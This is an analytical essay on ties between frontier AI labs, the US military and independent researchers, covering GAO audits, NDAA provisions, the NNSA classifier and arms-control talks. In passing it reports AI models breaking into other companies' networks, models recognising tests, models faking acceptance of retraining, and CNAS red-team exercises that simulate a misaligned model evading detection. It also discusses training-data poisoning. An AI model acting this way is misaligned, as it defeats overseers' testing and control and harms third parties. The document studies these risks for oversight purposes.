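*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff had more programmes to cover, some in fields they didn't know, and told the auditors that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. An appendix shows that the number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Its staffing figures add up to 45 civilian posts by January 2026,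 a slight recovery since the cut.

The armed services still run their own tests, and former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. The office deals with weapon programmes, so it might never have reviewed a chatbot on GenAI.mil anyway. The loss to outsiders is clearer, because arms-control researchers can't learn from test results without access to them. By 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

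KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a second GAO report, from October 2026, for which auditors surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage. Military Times reports that the division teaching those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February.

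Hegseth's January 2026 strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. He wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

CNAS and others read this as a remark about AI alignment. It could also be about bureaucratic alignment, meaning getting every office to agree. The strategy doesn't define the word, and when Hegseth repeated the line in a speech that month, he had been complaining about staffing and committees. If he did mean AI, the sentence isn't absurd, since an army that waits for a perfect system may lose to one that doesn't. But he didn't say how imperfect a system may be, or for which jobs. A safety engineer could work with a looser threshold in wartime but would still need to know what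 it was.

### Separation or haste?

The losses to testing are well documented, but the harm to people is harder to establish. The strongest evidence comes from Gaza. Khlaaf and West cite reports that the Israeli military used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, although such models were known to be weak in Arabic. They also cite an algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from nearby mobile phones, but ignored phones that were switched off and children without phones. They conclude that AI targeting systems contributed to the civilian death toll. They are probably right, but it is hard to separate deaths caused by faulty software from deaths that commanders had decided to accept.

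Anyone who compared the phone algorithm's estimates with a real count of people would have found the problem, without help from an alignment researcher. The Patriot deaths are also documented, and they involved a weapon that came out of established defence testing long before frontier labs existed. There seems to be no public case in which investigators traced a death in war to a misaligned frontier model. That danger is plausible but still a forecast, though secrecy would make a case hard to detect.

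Haste explains the recent American decisions better than the separation between labs and military researchers does. The Pentagon's test office had the expertise, and Hegseth cut its staff anyway. Better contact with Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't have saved those jobs. Staff shortages matter too. The Pentagon's council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and officials told GAO that its organisers had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

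Where extra time wouldn't close a gap, separation explains it better than time pressure does. The labs wrote their first frameworks in 2023 without failure rates for military tasks, though the military wasn't rushing them. A tester with a whole year for each model would still get an overly favourable result if she didn't know that the model could recognise a test.

The two problems make each other worse. A tester with 30 days per model has little time to learn about alignment from a lab, and the lab has little reason to teach her if its customer sees testing as an obstacle.

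## Which attempts to connect them have been made, and what came of them?

Since 2018, governments, labs and international bodies have set up at least a dozen channels that could connect AI developers with people who understand military risk. This section compares them by who takes part, what information flows in which direction, whether independent researchers are included, and what changed as a result. Most connect officials with either labs or independent researchers, and very few connect labs with independent researchers.

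### Ethical principles and a commission, 2018 to 2021

The Defense Innovation Board is a group of outsiders who advise the Pentagon on technology. In 2018, the year of the Maven protest, defence officials asked it to propose ethical principles for AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board, and its members included technology executives and academics. The board consulted more than a hundred experts and held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Heather Roff, who had worked both on autonomous weapons and at DeepMind, helped draft the principles.

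The Defense Innovation Board recommended in October 2019 that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its principles cover combat and non-combat systems, so they apply to decision support as well as weapons. To count as reliable, a system must have an explicit, well-defined use and pass tests for it, which is close to what safety engineers ask for. The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020 and wrote them into its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

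This is one of the few cases where independent researchers helped change written American policy on military AI. GAO found in its survey of military AI projects that practice has followed unevenly. The researchers' expertise went only to the Pentagon, and no lab had to change what it was doing.

Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its fifteen commissioners included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but nobody from OpenAI, DeepMind or an arms-control organisation. The commission did much of its early work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, had to sue for access to the commission's records and meetings, and won access to both.

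In its final report of March 2021, the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. It also urged the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control that decision. The commission may have contributed to that agreement, but arms-control specialists had been urging the same thing for years.

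### Testers with access to the labs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American institute that tests frontier models. In August 2024, when it had a different name, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it examine their major models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary. OpenAI has a similar agreement with Britain's institute, according to OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*.

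The labs and government testers share information with each other, and this has led to quick changes. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But the first tests that CAISI and its British counterpart published, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the models' safeguards, not targeting or military advice.

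CAISI also leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, whose remit includes "conventional military capabilities". Its founding members in November 2024 included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories, but no AI labs, universities or non-profits. On paper, this is the right combination, because people who can test unreleased models work alongside people who know weapons. The taskforce doesn't seem to have published anything on conventional military uses, though it may have done classified work.

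In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI says it wants CAISI to become the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. That would give CAISI's testers more influence over the labs, but it wouldn't by itself lead anyone to test what happens when an American officer relies on a model to rank targets.

A Pentagon pilot came closer to testing real use. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a crowdsourced red-teaming exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and reported the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried out three language models on two military medical tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases.

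Summaries of patient notes and intelligence reports can both fail by leaving out an important detail. The clinicians were well placed to notice such omissions because they knew what a colleague would need to read. The Pentagon planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for testing other systems, but it didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers learned anything from the exercise. There seems to have been no similar public exercise with intelligence analysts or targeting officers, though the method would suit them.

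### The working group and the task force

When OpenAI revised its agreement with the Pentagon on 2 March 2026, it said the department planned to convene a working group of frontier labs, cloud providers, and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be "an important forum" on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The plan to include operational staff was promising because they know how people use the models.

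There seems to be no public report that the group ever met. It could have met without announcing it, especially if the discussions were classified. But the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the day after OpenAI's announcement, which probably made it harder to bring all the leading labs together. Even if the group did meet, its announced membership did not include independent researchers.

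The Pentagon's earlier contracts with the labs had a similar purpose. When the department's AI office announced them in July 2025, it wrote that they would help the companies "to understand and address critical national security needs" (CDAO, 2025). The contracts also allow for joint exercises and shared forecasts of risk.

More contact followed the summer's security incidents. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret. In October, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a new presidential task force had adopted its charter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, is a member. He threatened to use export controls and other powers against labs that don't cooperate with the government, according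 to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

Michael knows more than most officials about how the military uses these models, so he could bring military questions into a discussion that has mostly been about cyberattacks and loss of control. But a lab that expects punishment has less reason to volunteer what it knows about its model's faults. So far, the task force has no public results on military use.

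### What Congress ordered

Congress tried to set up a more durable arrangement through four sections of the annual defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025.

In section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA, Congress told the Pentagon to form a team under its chief AI officer and write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles, according to ETO AGORA's online copy of the text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The level of assessment must depend on "ultimate use case-based risk". This is very close to what Khlaaf and West asked for, because the same model could face a stricter assessment for ranking targets than for drafting supply requests.

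Every team member Congress named comes from the Pentagon. The team may accept assessments by other federal agencies, so it could use CAISI's results, but the text has no equivalent rule for universities or non-profits. Congress gets a briefing after each milestone. The Pentagon doesn't have to publish the framework or the assessments.

The Pentagon had to form the team by June 2026, but it has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, point out that labs release new models several times a year. They also note that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement rules so they could adopt the newest models quickly. If both deadlines are met, the Pentagon will have new rules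 for buying models about eight months before it has a framework for assessing them.

The team is also required to assess only "major" systems, and one condition is that at least 500 people in the department use the system each year. The officer's ranking tool would be exempt if only 300 officers used it, however many people it helped to target. Basumallik and colleagues make the general point that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The definition also excludes systems still in research, which is reasonable for a laboratory experiment but less so for a prototype that the military is about to field.

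Congress created a second group in section 1535, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most of the other members are senior officers and officials. Its job is to prepare the Pentagon for AI more advanced than any that exists now, which includes drawing up guardrails for human decision-making and studying whether commanders could still override the systems.

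*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (ETO AGORA, 2025) gives outsiders one limited way to join the committee. The defence secretary may add representatives of "innovation centers", and the section defines the ecosystem around such centres to include companies and universities. He could therefore appoint an academic who works at such a centre, but he doesn't have to. The committee's report, due on 31 January 2027, is more useful to independent researchers because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

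That report may contain little, because the committee has no staff or budget of its own and could meet only three or four times before the report is due if it meets no more often than the law requires. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee, although the deadline was 1 April. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans, but he was mainly interested in competition with China.

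Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for publicly available models that they host in classified environments, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. Outsiders can examine these models only in their public form. If the agencies tested both forms and published even a rough comparison, outsiders would learn how far their own results apply to the classified versions, but the summary of the section mentions no duty to publish.

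Section 224 provides for National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institutes. CNAS suggests they could build realistic test environments. If the Pentagon places the institutes at universities and lets their staff publish, they could do more for independent research than the other three sections combined.

Some independent groups did influence the act. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped keep section 1533 in the final version. This is the group's own account, but such lobbying is ordinary. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and has worked with OpenAI, explained the new provisions in *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) and warned that misalignment could lead to loss of control in high-stakes settings such as the military. An organisation that knows the labs well has therefore started to work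 on military deployment.

### What CNAS would add

In March 2026 CNAS recommended ways to carry out sections 1533, 1535 and 6603. Some of its advice addresses the problem that models can recognise a test. It recommends that the government build copies of real national-security systems for testing, much as cyber specialists practise on imitation networks. It also proposes exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned model. The team would get the same access as the model, such as email accounts or code repositories, and try to do harm undetected. This tests the safeguards around the model, so it is useful even if nobody can tell whether the model itself is misaligned.

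CNAS also recommends having alignment specialists in government, evaluators independent of the developer, and experts who already have security clearances and could help in a crisis. It advises agencies to buy from at least two developers so that one model can check another. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, but the break with Anthropic explains that better than think-tank advice does.

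The independent evaluators matter most for connecting the two groups because they could examine a military system without being its seller, even if secrecy limited what they could publish. But CNAS mostly wants to bring knowledge of alignment into the government, and doesn't propose giving the labs knowledge of humanitarian law or targeting.

A House Armed Services Committee draft of the next act lists an "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" for the Pentagon, along with a framework for deploying models rapidly. A record of incidents would address one of the largest gaps, because nobody outside the military can now count how often its AI fails, though its usefulness to labs and researchers would depend on who can read it.

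### Advisers and principles inside the labs

The labs have also recruited outside advisers. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a national-security advisory council whose members included former senators; Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary; and Jill Hruby, who had run the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. They know how the government works and what its concerns are, but they are much less likely to have measured how officers respond to a model's advice. Anthropic hasn't published the council's advice, so we can't say what it changed.

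Anthropic has a closer link to independent research through Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, which employs several specialists in military AI. In June 2025 he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. His dual role also creates a possible conflict of interest when CNAS gives advice on the labs.

OpenAI published principles for its national-security work in July 2026, and describes how it wrote them in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, helped run the process and gave his independent judgement. The company also held listening sessions with staff. The document names no humanitarian lawyer, weapons tester or scholar of military decision-making.

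The principles nevertheless contain much of what such people would have told OpenAI. OpenAI writes that human judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to check it. This is the position of the officer with ten seconds per target. OpenAI also wants people to decide in advance what type of target a system may engage and to set "limits on duration and geographical scope". The ICRC had recommended nearly the same limits in 2021, and the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons used similar wording in 2023.

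Someone at OpenAI had evidently read the arms-control literature or spoken to someone who had. This is some of the best evidence against a complete separation, and it would not have appeared in a search for joint papers or meetings.

The effect on practice is harder to judge. OpenAI doesn't rule out targeting, but a system that automates much of the process gets "heightened scrutiny", and reviewers must consider how close it is to the use of force and whether people can manage it. OpenAI's principles don't require a human decision on every action and could allow a system that selects its own targets within limits people have set. They are looser than the company's contractual restriction, which bars directing autonomous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the principles in the wording of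 that restriction.

OpenAI compares its future decisions to a body of case law, but it promises to share them with its own staff, as far as law and security allow. A humanitarian lawyer outside the company who might object to a decision would probably never hear of it. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, previously worked in defence policy, most recently as deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary. Her background gives OpenAI another tie to the military, and a useful one, but it doesn't give independent researchers access to the company.

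In August OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits to government oversight bodies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), the company will help these bodies build tools for reviewing what a model was given, what it answered and how its answer affected a decision. Such a tool could reveal whether a bad target came from the model or from an old phone record. OpenAI promises to consult civil society and technical experts about the tools, but only authorised officials will see the findings. The programme was due to run for a year, so it is too early to expect results.

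### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency Hruby used to run, has gone further than any of the lab channels above. It began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started testing whether Claude would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic put a version of the model in a top-secret environment so the specialists could ask questions they couldn't have typed into a public website.

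The next step was a classifier, a program that flags conversations with Claude that look like attempts to build a weapon. This was difficult because a student's question about reactors can resemble a bomb-maker's. NNSA knew how to tell them apart, but much of its knowledge was classified, and Anthropic didn't want to give its users' messages to a nuclear weapons agency.

NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's engineers use it. Anthropic then generated artificial conversations, some dangerous and some harmless, and NNSA helped check that the classifier judged them correctly. In a test on about 300 artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

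A test of 300 prompts can't establish that false alarms are rare enough. Even if all 300 had been harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have had about a 5% chance of passing without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic, it flagged harmless conversations, including some about events in the Middle East, and the company added a step that looked at flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who hadn't known it was running.

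Independent researchers had no part in this work and can't check the list of warning signs. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now objected in *Wired* that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to reveal any wouldn't show that NNSA's questions had been thorough. She was right about the test of the model's knowledge, but her objection has less force against the classifier, which classifies what the user is trying to do.

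Classified expertise reached a lab and changed a product in under a year and a half. The order of events suggests that this was easier partly because Anthropic's safety framework already covered nuclear weapons. Anthropic listed CBRN weapons in its first framework in September 2023. A month later, President Biden ordered the Energy Department, NNSA's parent, to develop tests for nuclear risks from AI. When the two sides began work the following spring, each already had staff, a mandate and a name for the problem.

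But having a category for nuclear weapons didn't by itself bring a lab the same expertise. OpenAI's first framework also had one, yet more than a year later, in January 2025, the company wrote in its system card for the o3-mini model that its nuclear tests had used no classified information and that a full assessment would require working with the Energy Department.

Other differences between nuclear queries and targeting probably matter more. Everyone agreed on what Claude should do when someone asks how to build a nuclear bomb, but when a military customer wants help with targets, what Claude should do depends on the war. NNSA is also a single agency with a clear claim to the relevant knowledge, while knowledge about target lists is spread across commanders, lawyers, analysts and testers, who may disagree.

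In the nuclear case, Anthropic had the conversations and the government had the expertise, so each needed the other. In the military case, the government has both. The Pentagon can see what officers ask and what happens afterwards, while Anthropic can't read the prompts sent to Claude Gov. The military therefore has much less need to share what it knows, unless it wants Anthropic to fix something.

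The method could still transfer to some military tasks. Intelligence analysts could write an unclassified list of the details that a summary must never leave out, and a lab could generate artificial reports to test whether its model's summaries include them. Nobody would have to reveal a real source or target. If a lab added targeting errors to the risks its safety framework covers, its staff might get the time to do this, but that wouldn't persuade the Pentagon to supply the list.

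### Talks between states

Independent researchers have a much larger role in international talks. The best established talks are on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. ICRC lawyers, academics and campaigners attend, speak and circulate drafts. The expert group's influence on OpenAI's wording, direct or indirect, suggests that labs sometimes pick up what is said there.

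Before the review conference of November 2026, the group had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

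States agreed on a mandate to develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiations the month before. Both reactions are reasonable, since states have moved from discussion to drafting, but any of the countries that opposed a binding treaty in 2026 could do so again in 2028.

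The main news accounts of the conference don't mention any frontier lab. The talks concern autonomous weapons and mostly exclude decision support. A lab that sells a chatbot for ranking targets could reasonably think the eventual rules won't apply to it, and would have little reason to send anyone to Geneva.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly opened a separate discussion on military AI other than autonomous weapons, including decision support. The resolution invited industry and the scientific community to submit their views. It led to a UN report that collected the submissions, but not to any rules.

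The REAIM summits, on the responsible use of AI in the military, also cover the whole subject. Governments, militaries, companies, academics and campaigners attend. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the following year, 61 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training. Neither the United States nor China signed.

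The summit documents are voluntary and don't bind even their signatories. The summits are better understood as a place where independent researchers meet industry, though the industry participants are often defence contractors. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, was a prominent speaker in The Hague. There seems to be no public record of how many people from frontier labs have taken part, or what they said.

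In March 2024 UNIDIR tried a smaller format, starting a roundtable with Microsoft on AI, security and ethics. It brought together companies, researchers and other experts from several countries, some of them rivals. The group covers military AI in general, so decision support is in scope. In its first report, it recommended work on six subjects, including data practices, the role of people throughout a system's life, and how AI might destabilise relations between states.

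The roundtable comes closest of these formats to direct contact between AI companies and independent researchers on military risk. Engineers can also admit problems in a private discussion that their employers wouldn't mention in public. But the report gives the group's shared priorities, so readers can't tell what any company contributed or whether the company changed anything afterwards. No lab has publicly credited the roundtable with a new test or safeguard.

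### The attempts compared

The clearest changes to products came when someone with access gave a lab a specific fault to fix, as CAISI did, or a specific thing to detect, as NNSA did. Independent researchers weren't part of either exchange, and the attempts they did take part in mostly changed documents.

| Attempt | Frontier labs | Independent researchers | Main flow of information | Decision support in scope? | Result so far |
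|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board | Not as members | Advised; one helped to draft | Experts to Pentagon | Yes | Pentagon adopted the principles but follows them unevenly |
| National Security Commission | Not as members | Sued for access | Commissioners to Congress and president | Yes | Possible influence on nuclear policy |
| CAISI agreements | Yes | No role in the tests | Both ways, labs and testers | Not in the first published tests | OpenAI fixed security flaws |
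| TRAINS taskforce | No | No | Between agencies | Possibly | Nothing public |
| Crowdsourced red-teaming | Models not named | A non-profit helped to run it | Clinicians to Pentagon | Medical only | Over 800 findings |
| March 2026 working group | Yes | None announced | Unknown | Unknown | No reported meeting |
| Section 1533 team | No | No | Within government | Yes | Framework due June 2027 |
| Section 1535 committee | No | Only if appointed | Pentagon to Congress and public | Yes | Report due January 2027 |
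| Sections 224 and 6603 | Unclear | Possibly, through institutes | Unclear | Possibly | Nothing public |
| Anthropic's advisory council | Yes | Mostly former officials | Advisers to lab | Possibly | Nothing public |
| OpenAI's principles | Yes | One named outside adviser | Adviser and staff to management | Yes | Extra scrutiny of targeting uses |
| Nuclear classifier | Yes | No | NNSA to Anthropic | No | Working classifier |
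| UN expert group | No sign of them | Yes | Researchers to diplomats | Mostly not | Two-year drafting mandate |
| REAIM summits | No clear record | Yes | Among all participants | Yes | Voluntary declarations |
| UNIDIR roundtable | Participation unclear | Yes | Between companies and researchers | Yes | Six research priorities |

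## Would closer ties make military AI safer?

Most of those attempts assumed that more contact would make military AI safer. AI researchers argue in two recent position papers that it would, while critics at AI Now and elsewhere give reasons to keep AI developers and armed forces apart. The two sides mostly have different kinds of contact in mind, so they disagree less than one might expect.

### Rules that fit how models behave

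At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2025 for involving AI researchers. Their premises were that many dangers of AI weapons come from how learned models behave, that rules that ignore this behaviour will miss those dangers, and that AI researchers understand the behaviour better than the officials who write the rules.

The first premise is well supported. A developer might train a targeting model on many landscapes, then test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Those adjustments can make the model perform worse in the tropics, and nobody would notice until it was used in a war there.

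Simmons-Edler and colleagues support the second premise by examining the two main standards for human involvement. Humanitarian campaigners want "meaningful human control", and the Pentagon requires "appropriate human judgment", but neither comes with a way to measure whether it has been met. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a new review after a substantial change to a system, but it doesn't define "substantial" for a model. A supplier that retrained its model every month could argue that no single update was substantial enough to need a review.

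They propose a definition based on behaviour instead. A system needs extra oversight if it meets two criteria:

1. It can't function without machine learning, and the learned part brings risks particular to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings or getting worse after deployment.
2. Something the system does with machine learning contributes to a decision, or to advice, about using lethal force. It makes no difference whether a person supervises.

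An older heat-seeking missile steers by fixed rules towards a source of heat. Critics complain that the American definition of autonomous weapons could cover it, because nobody intervenes after launch. The behaviour-based definition excludes the missile because it has no learned model, but includes a drone that recognises tanks with a model trained on photographs. The drone can't find a target without that model, which might misidentify a tractor as a tank.

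| System | Needs a learned model? | Model contributes to lethal force? | Extra oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older heat-seeking missile | No | No | No |
| Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that homes in on radar | No | No | No |
| Drone with a model that recognises tanks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same drone, if a person approves each strike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone with a model that only avoids trees, while a pilot aims | Yes | No | No |
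| The officer's ranking of twelve targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Target list from a formula that someone wrote by hand | No | No | No |

The definition covers the officer's ranking tool, so no one has to settle whether it is decision support or a weapon. But it leaves out the handwritten formula, which could put the wrong people on a list just as often. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also call the systems they cover a subset of lethal autonomous weapons, even though their examples include Lavender, which recommends targets to people. Governments that resist binding rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to welcome a definition that extends the term to advisory software.

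The third premise is only partly right. AI researchers know how models fail in general, but few have seen how a particular sensor performs in rain or how a tired officer uses a target list. Defence testers know more about both. The argument therefore supports having AI researchers work alongside testers and lawyers. University researchers could do much of this work, but frontier labs are needed when it requires training records or unreleased models that only they have.

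### What could an inspector check?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more concerned with treaties. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, and they argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but isn't ready for AI. They say its existing tools can't handle models that escalate crises or only appear to accept retraining, so AI researchers must take a leading role in building new tools.

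Their best evidence is how inspectors verified a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads.

An inspector has no device that can show whether an AI weapon will wait for a person's approval. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and chip even though only one waits, and their owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. Access to the model wouldn't settle the matter either. Researchers are examining the internal parts of neural networks to try to work out what the networks have learned, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, and a rival government would be harder to convince.

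Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to develop ways for several countries to verify military AI without exposing all its secrets. The countries would first have to agree which weights, code, training data and logs inspectors could see. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. They hypothesize that computing power is more closely related to danger in military AI than in AI generally, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this.

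The hypothesis looks doubtful for weapons. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues examined the V-BAT, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its onboard computer performs about 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls applied only to chips at least 48 times as powerful. A limit on computing power might restrain the large models that help plan a campaign, but it would miss many drones.

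Fujimoto and Benz also discuss evidence against their position. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system, which they attribute to the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of the necessary skills, and the peaceful uses of most biological research. Military AI has all these problems, and software is harder to inspect than a laboratory. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

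They reply that these obstacles make the risks of military AI more urgent. That may be true, but urgency doesn't make a treaty easier to achieve. In both historical cases, politics seems to have mattered more than technical work. Experts had spent years working on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention when the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001. The neutron detector was useful because Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed to scrap the missiles.

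Better tools could still help, because leaders are reluctant to sign an agreement that nobody can check. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control and mention confidence-building measures as an alternative. They also recommend the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, as an example. Joseph Rotblat, who helped found Pugwash, had gained expertise on the Manhattan Project but left before it produced a bomb, so he no longer worked for the people who built the weapons.

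### Keeping commercial models out

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that it "may be necessary" to insulate military systems from commercial foundation models. One of their reasons is that engineers who build safety-critical systems must be able to trace every part to its source. For a commercial language model, they would need to know where an enormous number of web pages came from and who rated the model's answers during training.

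Without that knowledge, the military can't rule out sabotage. Someone could plant harmful examples on web pages that a lab is likely to collect, or take a job rating answers and rate them dishonestly. Khlaaf and colleagues add that outsiders can sometimes extract personal data from a commercial model by studying its answers.

A model that a government built only for its armed forces would solve part of this. It would still make mistakes, and an enemy who could observe its answers might still extract data. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore recommend assessing whether such models are feasible and more accurate, but they do not say that governments should build them.

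The Pentagon has gone in the opposite direction. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military. Tuning adds to what a commercial model has learned, but doesn't reveal where the original data came from. The May 2026 agreements also included Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which customers can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. That access makes it easier to adapt a model to a particular job, but a buyer can't reliably find poisoned training data by inspecting the finished model.

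Insulation would separate software, but the proposal does not rule out contact between people. A military that trained its own model would need advice from people who had trained one before.

### Who judges the risk?

In its contracts, the Pentagon asks labs to forecast the dangers of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now told The Intercept that letting labs decide such matters was a "subversion of democratic processes", and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She also questioned whether the labs were fit to design safeguards after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks. The break-ins are a fair reason for doubt, but the people who investigated them probably learned things about containing models that few outsiders know.

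A lab could reply that it only supplies evidence and the government decides, which is roughly how aircraft makers and their regulators divide the work. But a regulator with too few experts may come to depend on the company's judgement as well as its data. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. A smaller test office leaves the Pentagon more exposed to the same problem.

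Money can influence independent researchers too. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder (2024) studied the Pentagon's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, particularly those for AI researchers. He argues that calls for "basic research" still recruited academics into preparing for war, and that the label let them avoid moral questions about how the military might use their work. He calls the relationship mutual because academics also help set the Pentagon's research agenda. The calls are better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what academics did with the money.

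Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) describe another drawback of close ties. If armies come to depend on machine learning, governments may restrict publications, travel and international collaboration in the field. During the early Cold War the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead China's rocket programme. The researchers argue that similar restrictions on AI would fail because the code and expertise have already spread. The restrictions would also make independent safety research harder. But governments might impose them even if AI labs had no contact with the military, since the motive would be the technology's military value.

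In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed, as a partial remedy, that universities and companies publish their own rules for keeping civilian AI research independent, disclose military funding, and commit to separating civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and money. Students and junior researchers would do classified work only if they opted in. The same paper urges AI researchers to engage with the military, which is compatible with this separation because a researcher can explain to officials how a model fails without joining a weapons programme.

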